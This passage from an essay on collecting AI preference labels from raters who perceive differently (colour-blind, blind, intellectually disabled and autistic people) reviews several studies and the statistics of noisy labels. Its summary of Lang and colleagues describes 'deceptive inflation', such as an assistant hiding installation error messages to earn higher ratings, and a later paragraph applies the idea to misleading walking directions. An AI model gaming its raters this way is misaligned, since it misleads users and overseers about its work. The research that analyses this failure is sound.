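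For perceptual differences, a developer can make the more modest assumption that what people want from an output doesn't depend on whether it's presented in a form they can perceive. If the colour-blind man picks the red tomato once a caption names the colours, his earlier choices were errors, and if he still picks it half the time, he doesn't care about the colour. This assumption can also fail. The caption may suggest to him that the developer wants him to judge colour. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite an experiment in which an argument changed some people's minds about which choice was rational, so a changed answer doesn't always show what someone wanted all along.

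### Labels from people who perceive part of the output

Knowing what a rater can perceive helps, but sometimes not enough. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied raters who see only part of what an AI system did. These raters lack information about the output, which is a different problem from the one Siththaranjan and colleagues had studied, where the reward model lacks information about the rater.

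Lang and colleagues model a rater as someone who considers everything that might have happened, given what they saw, and judges the output by its average value over those possibilities. A colour-blind rater who thinks a tomato is equally likely to be red or green judges the image by the average of its value with a red tomato and its value with a green one. A reward model trained on such labels in the ordinary way learns how good outputs look to the rater instead of how good they are.

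Lang and colleagues describe two ways for this to go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the trained model makes raters overestimate its work. For example, an assistant that installs software might hide the error messages when an installation fails, so that the user rates it more highly. In overjustification, the model gives up something of real value to avoid looking worse than it is, for example by printing a long, unwanted log to show that the installation worked. They proved that a model must be doing at least one of these things if it scores highest on such feedback but is worse than the truly best model, which scores lower. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, and it covers DPO as well as ordinary RLHF.

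Labels from a screen reader user could teach a model to tolerate mistakes in a chart that has no text description, because she never hears about them. They could also teach it to convince her that a simple chart is right by describing it line by line, which takes up her time.

Lang and colleagues then asked how much a developer could recover with unlimited labels and a correct model of what the rater believes. They proved that the labels determine the value of every outcome, up to a constant, except for differences that cancel out in the rater's beliefs. The colour-blind rater's labels fix only the average value of a red tomato and a green one. If that average is 0.5, red could be worth 1 and green 0, both could be worth 0.5, or green could be worth 10 and red −9. A reward that strongly favours the wrong colour therefore fits his labels perfectly, even if the developer knows exactly what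 he can see.

Lang and colleagues also tried the correction on a simulated rater in four versions of the software example. Ordinary training led to the wrong behaviour every time, and modelling the rater's beliefs fixed three of the four cases. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the labels had left the answer open. They also proved that when nothing cancels out, a small mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the values. This is useful for colour vision, because tests and simulations show the developer roughly what a rater misses. It is much harder to model what a slow reader took in before giving up on a long answer.

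Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, explain what extra data would distinguish an error from a preference. They treat an output as a list of features and suppose a rater adds up the value of the features they believe are present. In one example, a person scores blocks of code that may contain security flaws. If the person never notices a flaw, a reward that favours flaws fits the scores as well as one that penalises them. Adding one block in which the person does notice the flaw is enough to tell the two rewards apart, even though they still miss it in other blocks.

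For the colour-blind rater, the extra item could be a pair of images in which the tomatoes also differ in lightness. One pair is enough in the example only because it uses exact scores and assumes the developer knows what the person noticed each time. Ordinary preference labels are noisier, so a developer would need dozens of such pairs.

### A test with people who have intellectual disabilities

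The closest real test of these questions is in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization*. Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025) trained language models to simplify German news sentences for people with intellectual disabilities. They used preference labels from people in that group, and trained matching models on labels from experts in text simplification.

The researchers trained four open models, each on 3,600 sentences paired with professional simplifications, and kept three. Each of the three wrote 20 simplifications of each of 8,000 sentences. Thirteen people with a background in computational linguistics assembled pairs from these, looking for good simplifications that took different approaches. They judged that both texts gave the same amount of information in nearly 80% of the pairs. The researchers used 3,009 pairs for training and testing.

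Fifteen people with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities chose between the texts on a tablet by pressing a button marked "I understand this text better" in German. A coordinator read the instructions aloud and went through examples with them. The researchers hid the original sentence from them to reduce reading. Four experts, two of whom could see the original, judged the same pairs. In a later round, the experts averaged 180 pairs an hour and the disabled raters averaged 60.

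The researchers planned to measure self-agreement by showing each person 40 to 45 pairs twice, with the two texts in random order each time. They scored it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when a person's answers match as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always match. They measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 and 1 also mean chance-level and perfect agreement.

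| | Raters with intellectual disabilities | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 15 | 4 |
| Self-agreement (kappa) | −0.045 to 0.300 | 0.376 to 0.755 |
| Agreement within the group (alpha), for each model's texts | 0.019, 0.003, −0.016 | 0.324, 0.248, 0.536 |
| Choices of the left-hand text | 36.65% | 47.44% |
| Win rates of the three models trained on their labels | 0.52, 0.51, 0.44 | 0.61, 0.61, 0.61 |

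Only 10 of the 15 disabled raters have a kappa, because the researchers left three out of training and two missed the sessions with repeated pairs. The win rate is the share of about 300 held-out pairs in which DPO favoured the text the rater chose over the one they rejected. A model that had learned nothing would score about 0.5.

Gao and colleagues also trained models on labels from only the four most self-consistent disabled raters, and the win rates became 0.51, 0.61 and 0.58. The largest gain, which they report as 32%, is the relative rise from 0.44 to 0.58. Models trained on the experts' labels predicted these four people's choices no better than chance, with win rates fluctuating around 0.5 during training.

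Finally, the same four people compared texts that each model had written before and after DPO, without knowing which was which. Averaged over the three models, they chose the post-DPO text 39%, 39%, 45% and 51% of the time, so three of the four tended to prefer the model before it was trained on their group's labels. By contrast, three of the four experts preferred the post-DPO versions of the models trained on expert labels.

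### The ceiling on a win rate

Noisy labels limit the win rate of any model, however good, so a low win rate doesn't by itself show that people with intellectual disabilities have no stable preferences between texts, or that DPO can't learn them. Suppose a rater's true choice is the text she would pick most often if she saw the same pair many times, and she picks it with probability q each time.

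1. Her answers to a repeated pair match if both are her true choice or neither is, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)².
2. If the labels are balanced, so that neither answer is more common overall, chance alone would make half of them match.
3. Kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most it could be: (q² + (1 − q)² − ½) / ½ = (2q − 1)².

Solving for q, the share of a rater's labels that match her true choices, gives (1 + √kappa) / 2. A kappa of zero gives 0.5, which is guessing. The best disabled rater's kappa of 0.300 gives a q of about 0.77, and the best expert's 0.755 gives 0.93. Even a perfect model of a rater's true choices would match only that share of her labels, so its win rate can't exceed q.

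The real ceiling may be lower, because the calculation treats all pairs as equally hard. A rater who is certain about 30% of pairs and guesses on the rest also has a kappa of 0.30, but picks her true choice only 65% of the time. Perceptual errors tend to follow this pattern, since a colour-blind rater guesses only on pairs where the choice depends on colour. Kappa also measures only consistency, so a rater who always picks the shorter text without reading either would have a kappa of 1.

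Kappa averages about 0.07 for the disabled raters and 0.57 for the experts, which puts the ceilings at roughly 0.63 and 0.88. If a model predicts true choices with accuracy a, its win rate is

a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q).

The expert-trained models' win rate of 0.61 therefore implies an accuracy of about 65%. A model that predicted the disabled raters' true choices just as accurately would have a win rate of only 0.54. With 300 test pairs, the margin of error is nearly six percentage points, so the observed win rates of 0.52 and 0.51 could mean either that DPO worked equally well for both groups or that it taught the models nothing.

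Low self-agreement can also explain most of the disagreement among the disabled raters. If two people share every true choice but each picks it with probability q, their expected agreement is again (2q − 1)². Given their self-agreement, that is about 0.07 for the disabled raters and about 0.56 for the experts, whose actual agreement was only 0.25, 0.32 and 0.54. These figures are therefore better evidence of different tastes among the experts than among the disabled raters, although some of the experts' disagreement may come from the fact that only two of them saw the original sentences.

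The poor transfer from expert labels is weak evidence for the same reason. Even if both groups wanted the same thing, an expert-trained model should match only about 56% of the choices of the four most self-consistent disabled raters. Reliably distinguishing 56% from 50% takes more than 500 pairs.

The gains from using only those four raters are also hard to interpret. The researchers tested the models on the same people's labels, which allow a higher maximum score, so the win rate could rise even if the models predicted true choices no better. Luck probably also affected which raters ranked highest. With about 42 repeated pairs, each person's kappa has a margin of error of about 0.3, so among ten people who guessed every time, the best would typically score above 0.2.

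### Noisy labels, a poor task or a weak method

The repeated pairs show that the disabled raters' labels were noisy, but not why. Some of the noise came from raters favouring one button. The texts appeared in random order, so a person who judged only the texts would choose the left-hand one about half the time. The raters chose it 36.65% of the time, which is what we would see if about 27% of presses went to the right-hand button regardless of the text. If that were the only noise, kappa would be about 0.54, much higher than any of these raters achieved. But the share of presses made regardless of the text may be larger, because raters who favour the left cancel out raters who favour the right. Gao and colleagues found that some people consistently favoured one side, and suspect that they had not followed the task.

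The pairs may also have been too difficult to judge. The same model had written both texts, and a person had selected both as good simplifications. The researchers report that the disabled raters sometimes struggled because they had to choose one text even when the two were very similar or equally suitable. The experts were much more consistent on these pairs, but they may have been applying professional rules, such as a preference for splitting long sentences, rather than noticing which text they found easier to read.

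Other people also disagree about simplicity. *Translate or Simplify First* (2026), a study of text simplification in English and French, reports a kappa between annotators of 0.216 for how simple a text was relative to the original and 0.360 for how much information it had lost. These figures suggest that low agreement on simplicity is partly due to the question itself, but they compare different people, so they don't show how often someone would repeat their own answer.

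The experts' results show that DPO can learn something from this kind of pair when the labels are fairly consistent. Gao and colleagues trained only with DPO, so nobody knows whether another method would have learned more from the disabled raters' labels. They could test the effect of noise with their existing data by reversing about a third of the experts' labels at random, which would lower the experts' kappa to 0.07, and training again. If the new models did as badly as those trained on the disabled raters' labels, noise alone could explain the gap between the groups. If they did clearly better, the disabled raters' labels would have some other problem, such as real differences in what each person finds easy.

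The final comparison is the best evidence that at least some of these raters had real preferences. A rater pressing at random would choose the versions before and after DPO about equally often. Two of the four people chose the later version only 39% of the time over 150 pairs, which is unlikely to be chance. Noise pulls such figures towards 50%, so their dislike of the later version was probably stronger than it looks. For the rater with a q of 0.77, an observed 39% corresponds to a true rate of about 30%.

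It is unclear what the four raters disliked. After DPO, two models' texts were less similar in meaning to the professional simplifications, while the third model's texts were about as similar as before. But the raters disliked the effect of training most in the third model, so a loss of meaning doesn't explain their choices.

### Which measurements work with these readers

Gao and colleagues suggest asking raters to judge one text at a time as good or bad, and training with KTO, which accepts such labels. Raters would no longer have to remember one text while reading another, which could greatly help people with intellectual disabilities. Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues (2024) found in *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* that participants with intellectual disabilities could repeat a median of 4.5 digits from memory, compared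 with 7 for participants without.

But the same study gives a reason for caution about single ratings. Eighteen people with intellectual disabilities and 18 without read 12 German texts on a tablet. Each person read some texts in the original, some simplified by professionals, and some simplified by software. They rated the difficulty of each text from 1 to 5 and then answered four multiple-choice questions about it. The app also recorded reading speed and how long they took to answer. Säuberli and colleagues assumed that the professional versions were easier than the originals, so a useful measure should detect the difference.

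For the readers with intellectual disabilities, the comprehension questions detected it best and the difficulty ratings worst. The researchers offer two explanations. First, these readers varied widely in ability and had received little guidance on how to use the scale, because more instructions would have added to their load. Second, when people lose interest and stop reading, their ratings could be anything, but their accuracy on the questions falls to the level of guessing, which was 25% because each question had four options. This group got 47.5% right, so they had understood a good deal, though far less than the other group, which got 92.8% right.

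Reading speeds were mostly similar across the versions, but they did show that some people skipped text. Some disabled readers had recorded speeds of thousands of words a minute, while others read 50 or fewer. The researchers found no clear cut-off between reading and skipping, because most people who skipped did so only some of the time. Skipping was not necessarily careless, since the text appeared again alongside the questions.

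KTO needs a simpler label than a five-point rating, so that label may still work better than comparisons. A developer could test this by giving the same people both tasks, repeating some items in each, and checking which labels better match their answers to comprehension questions.

### Telling the cases apart

No single measurement can distinguish between all the explanations for an unusual label, but several together can. Suppose most raters clearly prefer output A to output B, and one rater often chooses B. The table shows what a developer should expect from further tests.

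| Why this rater often chooses B | The same pair again, with sides swapped | "Are these the same or different?" | The pair in a format that is easier for this rater | Questions about the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't perceive the difference | Changes about half the time | Can't tell | Chooses A | Wrong about what the rater missed |
| Perceives it but doesn't care | Changes about half the time | Different | Still chooses each about half the time | Right |
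| Prefers B | Chooses B again | Different | Still chooses B | Right |
| Finds A too much effort | Chooses B again | Different | Chooses A | Right about the parts the rater reached |
| Presses the same button every time | Chooses A, because the sides have changed | Answers don't depend on the pair | No change in the pattern | Near the guessing level |

A developer who asks raters whether two outputs differ should include some identical pairs as a check. A rater who answers "different" for 80% of the pairs that differ and 80% of the identical ones isn't noticing the differences. The developer should ask only after the rater has chosen between the outputs, because the question could draw attention to something the rater would have ignored.

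The right change of format depends on the rater. It could be a caption for a colour-blind man, a table with proper markup for a blind woman, or having both texts read aloud for someone with an intellectual disability. If the rater still prefers B, the developer has good reason to treat the label as a preference, provided the new format removes the obstacle. A caption that names the colours, for example, doesn't help a colour-blind reader match the lines of a chart to their labels.

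Comprehension questions are especially useful for labels like those Gao and colleagues collected, because a rater can be wrong about which text she understands better. It is much harder to dispute which text she likes better. If she answers more questions correctly about the text she picked, her label is right even if every expert disagrees. If she misunderstands the text she picked and understands the other, her label is wrong about comprehension, though it may accurately record which text felt easier. In that case, a developer who wants to train a model to be understood should use her answers instead of her choice.

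Raters could also ask the model about what they can't perceive, as Lang and colleagues suggest for people who see only part of an AI system's work. A colour-blind rater could ask what colour the tomato is. But he would then be relying on the system he is supposed to judge, and a model that drew a green tomato by mistake might also describe it as red. A description from another person would be safer.

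All this takes time, so a developer would probably test only a sample of pairs and raters. Repeating pairs is the most demanding test if the aim is to measure one person's consistency. Reducing the margin of error on a rater's kappa from 0.3 to 0.14 takes about 200 repeated pairs, or more than three hours of extra work at 60 pairs an hour. At the €10 an hour that Gao and colleagues paid, this would cost about €33 per rater. The expense matters less than the burden on the raters, who have to read 200 pairs of texts a second time.

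## Can other people rate on behalf of those who perceive differently?

Repeated pairs and comprehension questions take time from people who are already hard to recruit, so a developer may want to ask other people instead. If sighted raters could predict what blind raters would choose, the developer would lose little by leaving blind raters out. Descriptions of images and charts are the best way to test this, because blind and sighted people have judged the same texts.

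### Four kinds of sentence about a chart

Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2022), in *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, sorted 2,147 sentences about charts into four levels. The examples here paraphrase their descriptions of a chart of caesarean births by income.

1. Construction: it is a bar chart with five income groups along the bottom and percentages up the side.
2. Statistics: the richest group has the highest rate, 31.7%, and the poorest has the lowest, 4.1%.
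3. Trends: the rate climbs steeply as income rises.
4. Context: the poorest may have fewer caesareans because they can't afford them.

The researchers then asked 30 blind and 90 sighted people which level would be most useful in a description. For each chart, a reader ranked four descriptions, one per level, from 1 (least useful) to 4 (most useful). Each blind reader ranked descriptions for all 15 charts, and each sighted reader did so for five. Each group produced 450 rankings of four descriptions, for a total of 3,600 ranked descriptions across both groups.

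Blind readers ranked statistics and trends highest, and construction and context lowest. Sighted readers ranked context first, followed by trends, statistics, and construction. The table shows which level each group ranked higher in each pairing.

| Pairing | Blind readers | Sighted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Construction or statistics | Statistics | Statistics |
| Construction or trends | Trends | Trends |
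| Construction or context | No clear difference | Context |
| Statistics or trends | No clear difference | Trends |
| Statistics or context | Statistics | Context |
| Trends or context | Trends | Context, but not significantly (p = 0.059) |

The paper's introduction says that the two groups agreed on the middle levels and diverged sharply on the lowest and highest. The rankings support this for context but hardly for construction, which both groups usually ranked last. A minority in both groups ranked construction first (101 of 450 rankings by blind readers and 87 by sighted readers). The groups also differed on statistics, which sighted readers ranked second from last.

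A developer who used sighted readers' choices as preference labels for blind users would get the first two pairings right and the pairing of statistics against context backwards. In two other pairings, the labels would record a clear preference that blind readers don't have, and in the last, they would lean toward the wrong option.

The readers' comments fit their rankings. Nineteen of the 30 blind readers insisted that a description should leave out the writer's interpretation, and one wanted "straight facts, not presumptions or guesstimates". Only four of the 90 sighted readers explicitly asked to leave out context, while 37 said the best descriptions tell a story or draw a conclusion. Twelve blind readers said a mixture of levels would be best, but the ranking task did not allow mixtures.

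The groups differed in more than eyesight. The sighted readers could already see the trend in the chart, so an explanation gave them something new. The blind readers had only a sentence saying what the chart was about and that it was inaccessible. The researchers recruited the blind readers through friends and Twitter, and the sighted readers through a crowdwork site. Sixty percent of the blind readers had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with 40% of the sighted readers.

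The context in the descriptions was also poor. The researchers assembled them from sentences by crowd workers, and the full texts in *Corpus Summary and Evaluation Materials*, a supplement to the study, include much guesswork. In one, a crowd worker blames rural teenage pregnancy partly on a possible lack of entertainment. Blind readers might have ranked context higher if an expert had written it.

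The supplement also shows that sighted raters can help by checking a description's accuracy. In one description of a chart of US interest rate targets, the rate levels off at about 5%, and in another it levels off at 6%. The real peak was 5.25%. A sighted reader can check both figures against the chart, but a blind reader who hears both descriptions learns only that one of them is wrong.

### What hiding the image achieves

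If seeing the chart is part of the problem, the developer could hide it from the sighted raters. *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (Zur, Kreiss and colleagues, 2024) used ratings collected this way. CLIP is a model that scores how well a text matches an image. It does not distinguish a description, which has to replace the image, from a caption, which adds to it. For one photograph of Jimi Hendrix, the description mentions his electric guitar and the caption gives the venue and date. CLIP scored the description higher than the caption for only 49.4% of images, which is about chance.

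The researchers trained CLIP on a large set of images, each with a description and a caption, until it favoured the description about 86% to 90% of the time. They then compared its scores with ratings of 68 descriptions from an earlier experiment. The raters were 16 blind or low-vision people, sighted people who saw the image, and sighted people who did not. The table gives the correlation between CLIP's scores and each group's ratings, before and after one of the researchers' four kinds of training.

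| Raters | Overall value | How well they could picture the image | Relevance of the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind or low-vision | 0.08 → 0.29 | 0.10 → 0.29 | 0.09 → 0.23 |
| Sighted, image hidden | −0.01 → 0.20 | 0.06 → 0.20 | 0.00 → 0.18 |
| Sighted, image shown | 0.14 → 0.25 | Not asked | 0.11 → 0.19 |

Training brought CLIP's scores closer to all three groups' ratings. This is useful for checking descriptions automatically, but it doesn't show that the groups agree with each other. If CLIP's scores correlate at 0.29 with blind people's ratings and 0.25 with sighted people's, the correlation between the two sets of ratings could be anything from −0.85 to almost 1.

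The figures also don't show that hiding the image makes sighted people rate more like blind people. After training, the correlation for overall value was slightly closer to the blind raters' when sighted raters saw the image than when it was hidden. But with 68 descriptions, each correlation has a margin of error of more than 0.2, so a difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. For blind raters' ratings of how well they could picture the image, the paper gives the correlation after the same training as 0.29 in one table and 0.38 in another.

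Hiding the image does let sighted raters judge how well the words alone help them picture it, which they can't do while looking at it. Like a blind reader, they have only the text to go on, and may notice that "the one on the left" is no help. But they can no longer tell whether the description is true, so they could give a high score to a vivid description of the wrong picture.

Even with the image hidden, a sighted rater still has a sighted person's visual memory and usually no experience of listening to web pages. Fifteen of the 16 blind and low-vision participants always or almost always relied on a screen reader when browsing. A developer could get some of the benefit of both hiding and showing the image by having the sighted rater first read the description alone and answer questions about what the image shows, then see the image and mark any mistakes in the description.

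### Sighted people as judges instead of writers

In *Sightation Counts*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked sighted raters who could see the image to assess descriptions of it, which is easier than writing them. Earlier projects had paid sighted people to write the descriptions, which is slow and tends to fill a dataset with the writers' own habits. In this study, AI models wrote four descriptions of each of about 1,000 school science diagrams. The 30 raters chose the better description in two pairs, scored all four for accuracy and three other qualities, and picked the best sentence in each.

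The researchers turned these assessments into about 16,000 preference pairs. About 2,000 are direct choices by the raters, and another 4,000 come from comparing average scores. The remaining 10,000 are artificial. Each contains two versions of a description, one without the sentence that a rater had picked as best and one without a different sentence, and the label favours the version that keeps the best sentence. Most of the data therefore depends on what sighted people found most important in a diagram.

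To check the result, the researchers trained two models on these pairs with DPO and recruited teachers from schools for the blind. Eight teachers who were blind or had low vision rated how useful each description would be as a summary and for answering multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Nine sighted teachers rated accuracy and estimated how useful the descriptions would be to blind people.

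Two of the comparisons were between a trained model and a larger untrained one. The trained model also wrote its descriptions using questions and answers about the diagram. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B), and ratings are out of 5.

| Rating | Untrained 72B | Trained 7B | Untrained 7B | Trained 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind teachers: useful as a summary | 3.95 | 4.30 | 3.85 | 4.13 |
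| Blind teachers: useful for multiple-choice questions | 3.70 | 4.55 | 4.53 | 4.58 |
| Blind teachers: useful for open-ended questions | 3.70 | 4.45 | 4.23 | 4.35 |
| Sighted teachers: useful to blind people | 3.35 | 2.98 | 4.65 | 4.28 |
| Sighted teachers: accurate | 3.30 | 3.28 | 4.75 | 4.50 |

The blind teachers rated the trained model's descriptions more useful on every measure, and the sighted teachers expected the opposite both times. An AI judge's ratings also agreed with the sighted teachers' estimates. Both groups of teachers rated seven comparisons, and the sighted teachers' estimate favoured the same side as the blind teachers' average usefulness rating in only three. Several of the differences were tiny, but the sighted teachers did about as well as guessing, even though they work with blind pupils every day and should be better than most people at predicting these ratings.

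Blind teachers liked what the trained models wrote, but the reason may be the questions and answers rather than the training with sighted raters. Training alone raised the blind teachers' ratings by an estimated average of 0.49 standard deviations for the 2B model and lowered them by 0.17 for the 7B model. The paper's introduction reports a gain of 1.67 in usefulness for the 2B model, but the detailed results show no gain in usefulness above 1.01.

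Even the 0.49 rise is doubtful. Without the questions and answers, the blind teachers' average rating for the 2B model fell from 3.33 before training to 2.62 after it. The researchers warn against comparing averages from different sets of pairs. Eight teachers covered seven sets of 40 diagrams, so many of the averages probably come from one person, and the rating may well have fallen because a stricter teacher rated the trained model. In that case the fall doesn't show that training made the model worse, but the same problem leaves Kang and colleagues with little evidence of a rise.

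The blind teachers' check was also incomplete because they couldn't see the diagrams and so did not rate accuracy. A description that sounded useful but contained a wrong label could have earned a 5. In the second comparison in the table, the sighted teachers judged the trained model slightly less accurate, which matters to a pupil who relies on its descriptions.

### Criteria from blind people, scores from sighted people

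In a later study, some of the same researchers asked blind people what mattered before collecting any scores from sighted people. Kim, An and colleagues (2025) studied AI directions for tasks such as finding the entrance to a shop in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* Six blind or low-vision people took part in the first round and four in the second, two of whom were new. The first-round participants rated whether the directions were frightening, possible to act on, informative enough and concise, and how good they were overall.

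The panel mostly found the directions reassuring and possible to follow, but disliked how the models presented them. They wanted a short overview, then obstacles, then steps, with distances in metres or paces and no stock warnings to watch out for cars. They disagreed about how much detail to include. In the second round, they preferred directions in the new format. They also preferred directions that a person had corrected, without knowing which ones had been corrected.

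The researchers then had 25 sighted people score a much larger set of directions that followed the format. They accepted that sighted people can't judge whether directions would frighten a blind person, so they replaced some of the panel's criteria with ones a sighted person could check against the photograph.

| What the blind panel rated | What the sighted annotators scored |
|---|---|
| Fear | Safety, and freedom from invented or muddled content |
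| Ability to act on the directions | Accuracy of directions, and accuracy of distances |
| Sufficiency | Sufficiency |
| Conciseness | Conciseness |
| Overall quality | Overall quality |

This keeps much of what the panel said. The safety scale, for example, deducts a point for stock warnings. But people can be frightened by safe directions or reassured by wrong ones. "Ten paces" may be correct according to the photograph but still be hard to follow for someone who is also feeling for a kerb with a cane.

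The last three of the seven scores can't be verified visually, although Kim and colleagues describe all seven that way. Annotators were instructed to judge whether the directions contain everything a blind person needs, and to rate them overall from "not useful at all" to "very useful for BLV [blind and low-vision] users". The correlation between sufficiency and the overall score is 0.85 in the paper's text but 0.33 in a figure caption. Either way, sufficiency was among the strongest influences on the overall score, and blind people had disagreed about the right amount of detail. The annotators' idea of enough information may match that of only some blind users.

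The researchers do not report having blind people check the sighted annotators' scores. The closest they came was testing an early version of their automatic scorer, which they had trained to favour the kind of format the panel liked. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.10 with the panel's ratings, almost unchanged by that training. On two general sets of image captions, its rank correlations with human ratings were above 0.5. The panel was small, so 0.10 is a rough estimate, but the result gives no reason to assume that a scorer built on the panel's stated preferences will agree with the panel's ratings.

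The sighted annotators did find problems that the panel could not. They marked nearly 1,000 sets of directions as containing invented, irrelevant, repeated or badly ordered content, and often found errors in direction and distance. Earlier directions from similar models had reassured the panel, who could not see the street. The two groups judged different batches, so the earlier directions may have been better. But if they contained similar errors, a model trained only on the panel's ratings would learn to sound reassuring while sending people the wrong way. This would be the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues describe, caused by the labels of the people the directions are meant to help.

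### A job coach and autistic workers

When people differ cognitively, there may be no photograph to check their judgements against. Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *"It's the only thing I can trust"*, asked 11 autistic people to put questions about their own social difficulties at work to a chatbot based on GPT-4 and to a human adviser whose identity the researchers had disguised. The participants strongly preferred the chatbot, but a coach who specialises in supporting autistic job-seekers reviewed its advice and worried that some of it was questionable.

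If the coach had supplied the labels, a reward model might have learned to give low scores to answers that the participants found most helpful. But the coach may have been right. Whether it was wise to send a blunt email to a manager depends on how the manager responds, and neither the worker nor the coach can tell that from the advice alone. The worker knows whether the answer made sense and how stressful it is to ask a colleague instead, while the coach has seen how employers react. With one coach and 11 workers, the study can't show whether autistic people and coaches generally disagree or whether this coach was unusually cautious.

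A developer should therefore hesitate to treat either side's label as a correction of the other's. The workers could instead say whether the advice was clear and whether they would feel able to follow it, and several coaches could say what they expect to happen if the workers followed it. Neither answer would replace evidence of what happened afterwards.

### Which questions to hand over

The case for substitute raters is strongest for facts that they can perceive and the original rater can't. A sighted person can confirm that a tomato is red, that a bar in a chart reaches 31.7%, or that a shop is on the left. A developer who asked only blind people to check these facts would let errors through.

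Sighted people are less reliable judges of usefulness, but they can help weed out the worst descriptions. Like the blind readers, they saw that a description of a chart's axes is little use without the data. They have more difficulty when all the candidates are reasonable, which is when developers most need preference labels. In text simplification, too, models trained on experts' labels failed to predict disabled raters' choices, though this may be because the disabled raters' labels were noisy.

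Sighted people can also apply a rule that blind people have given them. Once blind users have objected to "click the green button", a sighted rater can look for buttons identified only by colour, just as the annotators could look for stock warnings. Rules work less well where blind people disagree, as they did about detail.

Effort and comfort are even harder for other people to rate. A program can calculate how long an answer takes to hear at 300 words a minute, and a sighted rater can check that the output contains the information by answering questions with the image hidden. Neither method shows how tiring the information was to find, or whether a blind pedestrian would trust the directions enough to set off.

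Hiring more substitutes doesn't solve this. In the earlier Excel example, one blind rater would probably pick the answer that blind users prefer, while a majority of 1,000 sighted raters would almost certainly pick the other one.

Before relying on substitutes, a developer could have sighted and blind raters label the same pairs, since none of the studies of descriptions reports how often a sighted and a blind person picked the same text from a pair. One hundred pairs would be enough to estimate this agreement rate to within about ten percentage points. The developer should compare it with how often two blind raters agree, not with 100%. If two blind raters agree on 70% of pairs and a sighted rater agrees with them on 68%, the sighted rater is almost as good as another blind rater for that kind of output. If the sighted rater agrees on only 50%, the developer should keep asking blind people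 which description is better and use the sighted rater to check the facts.
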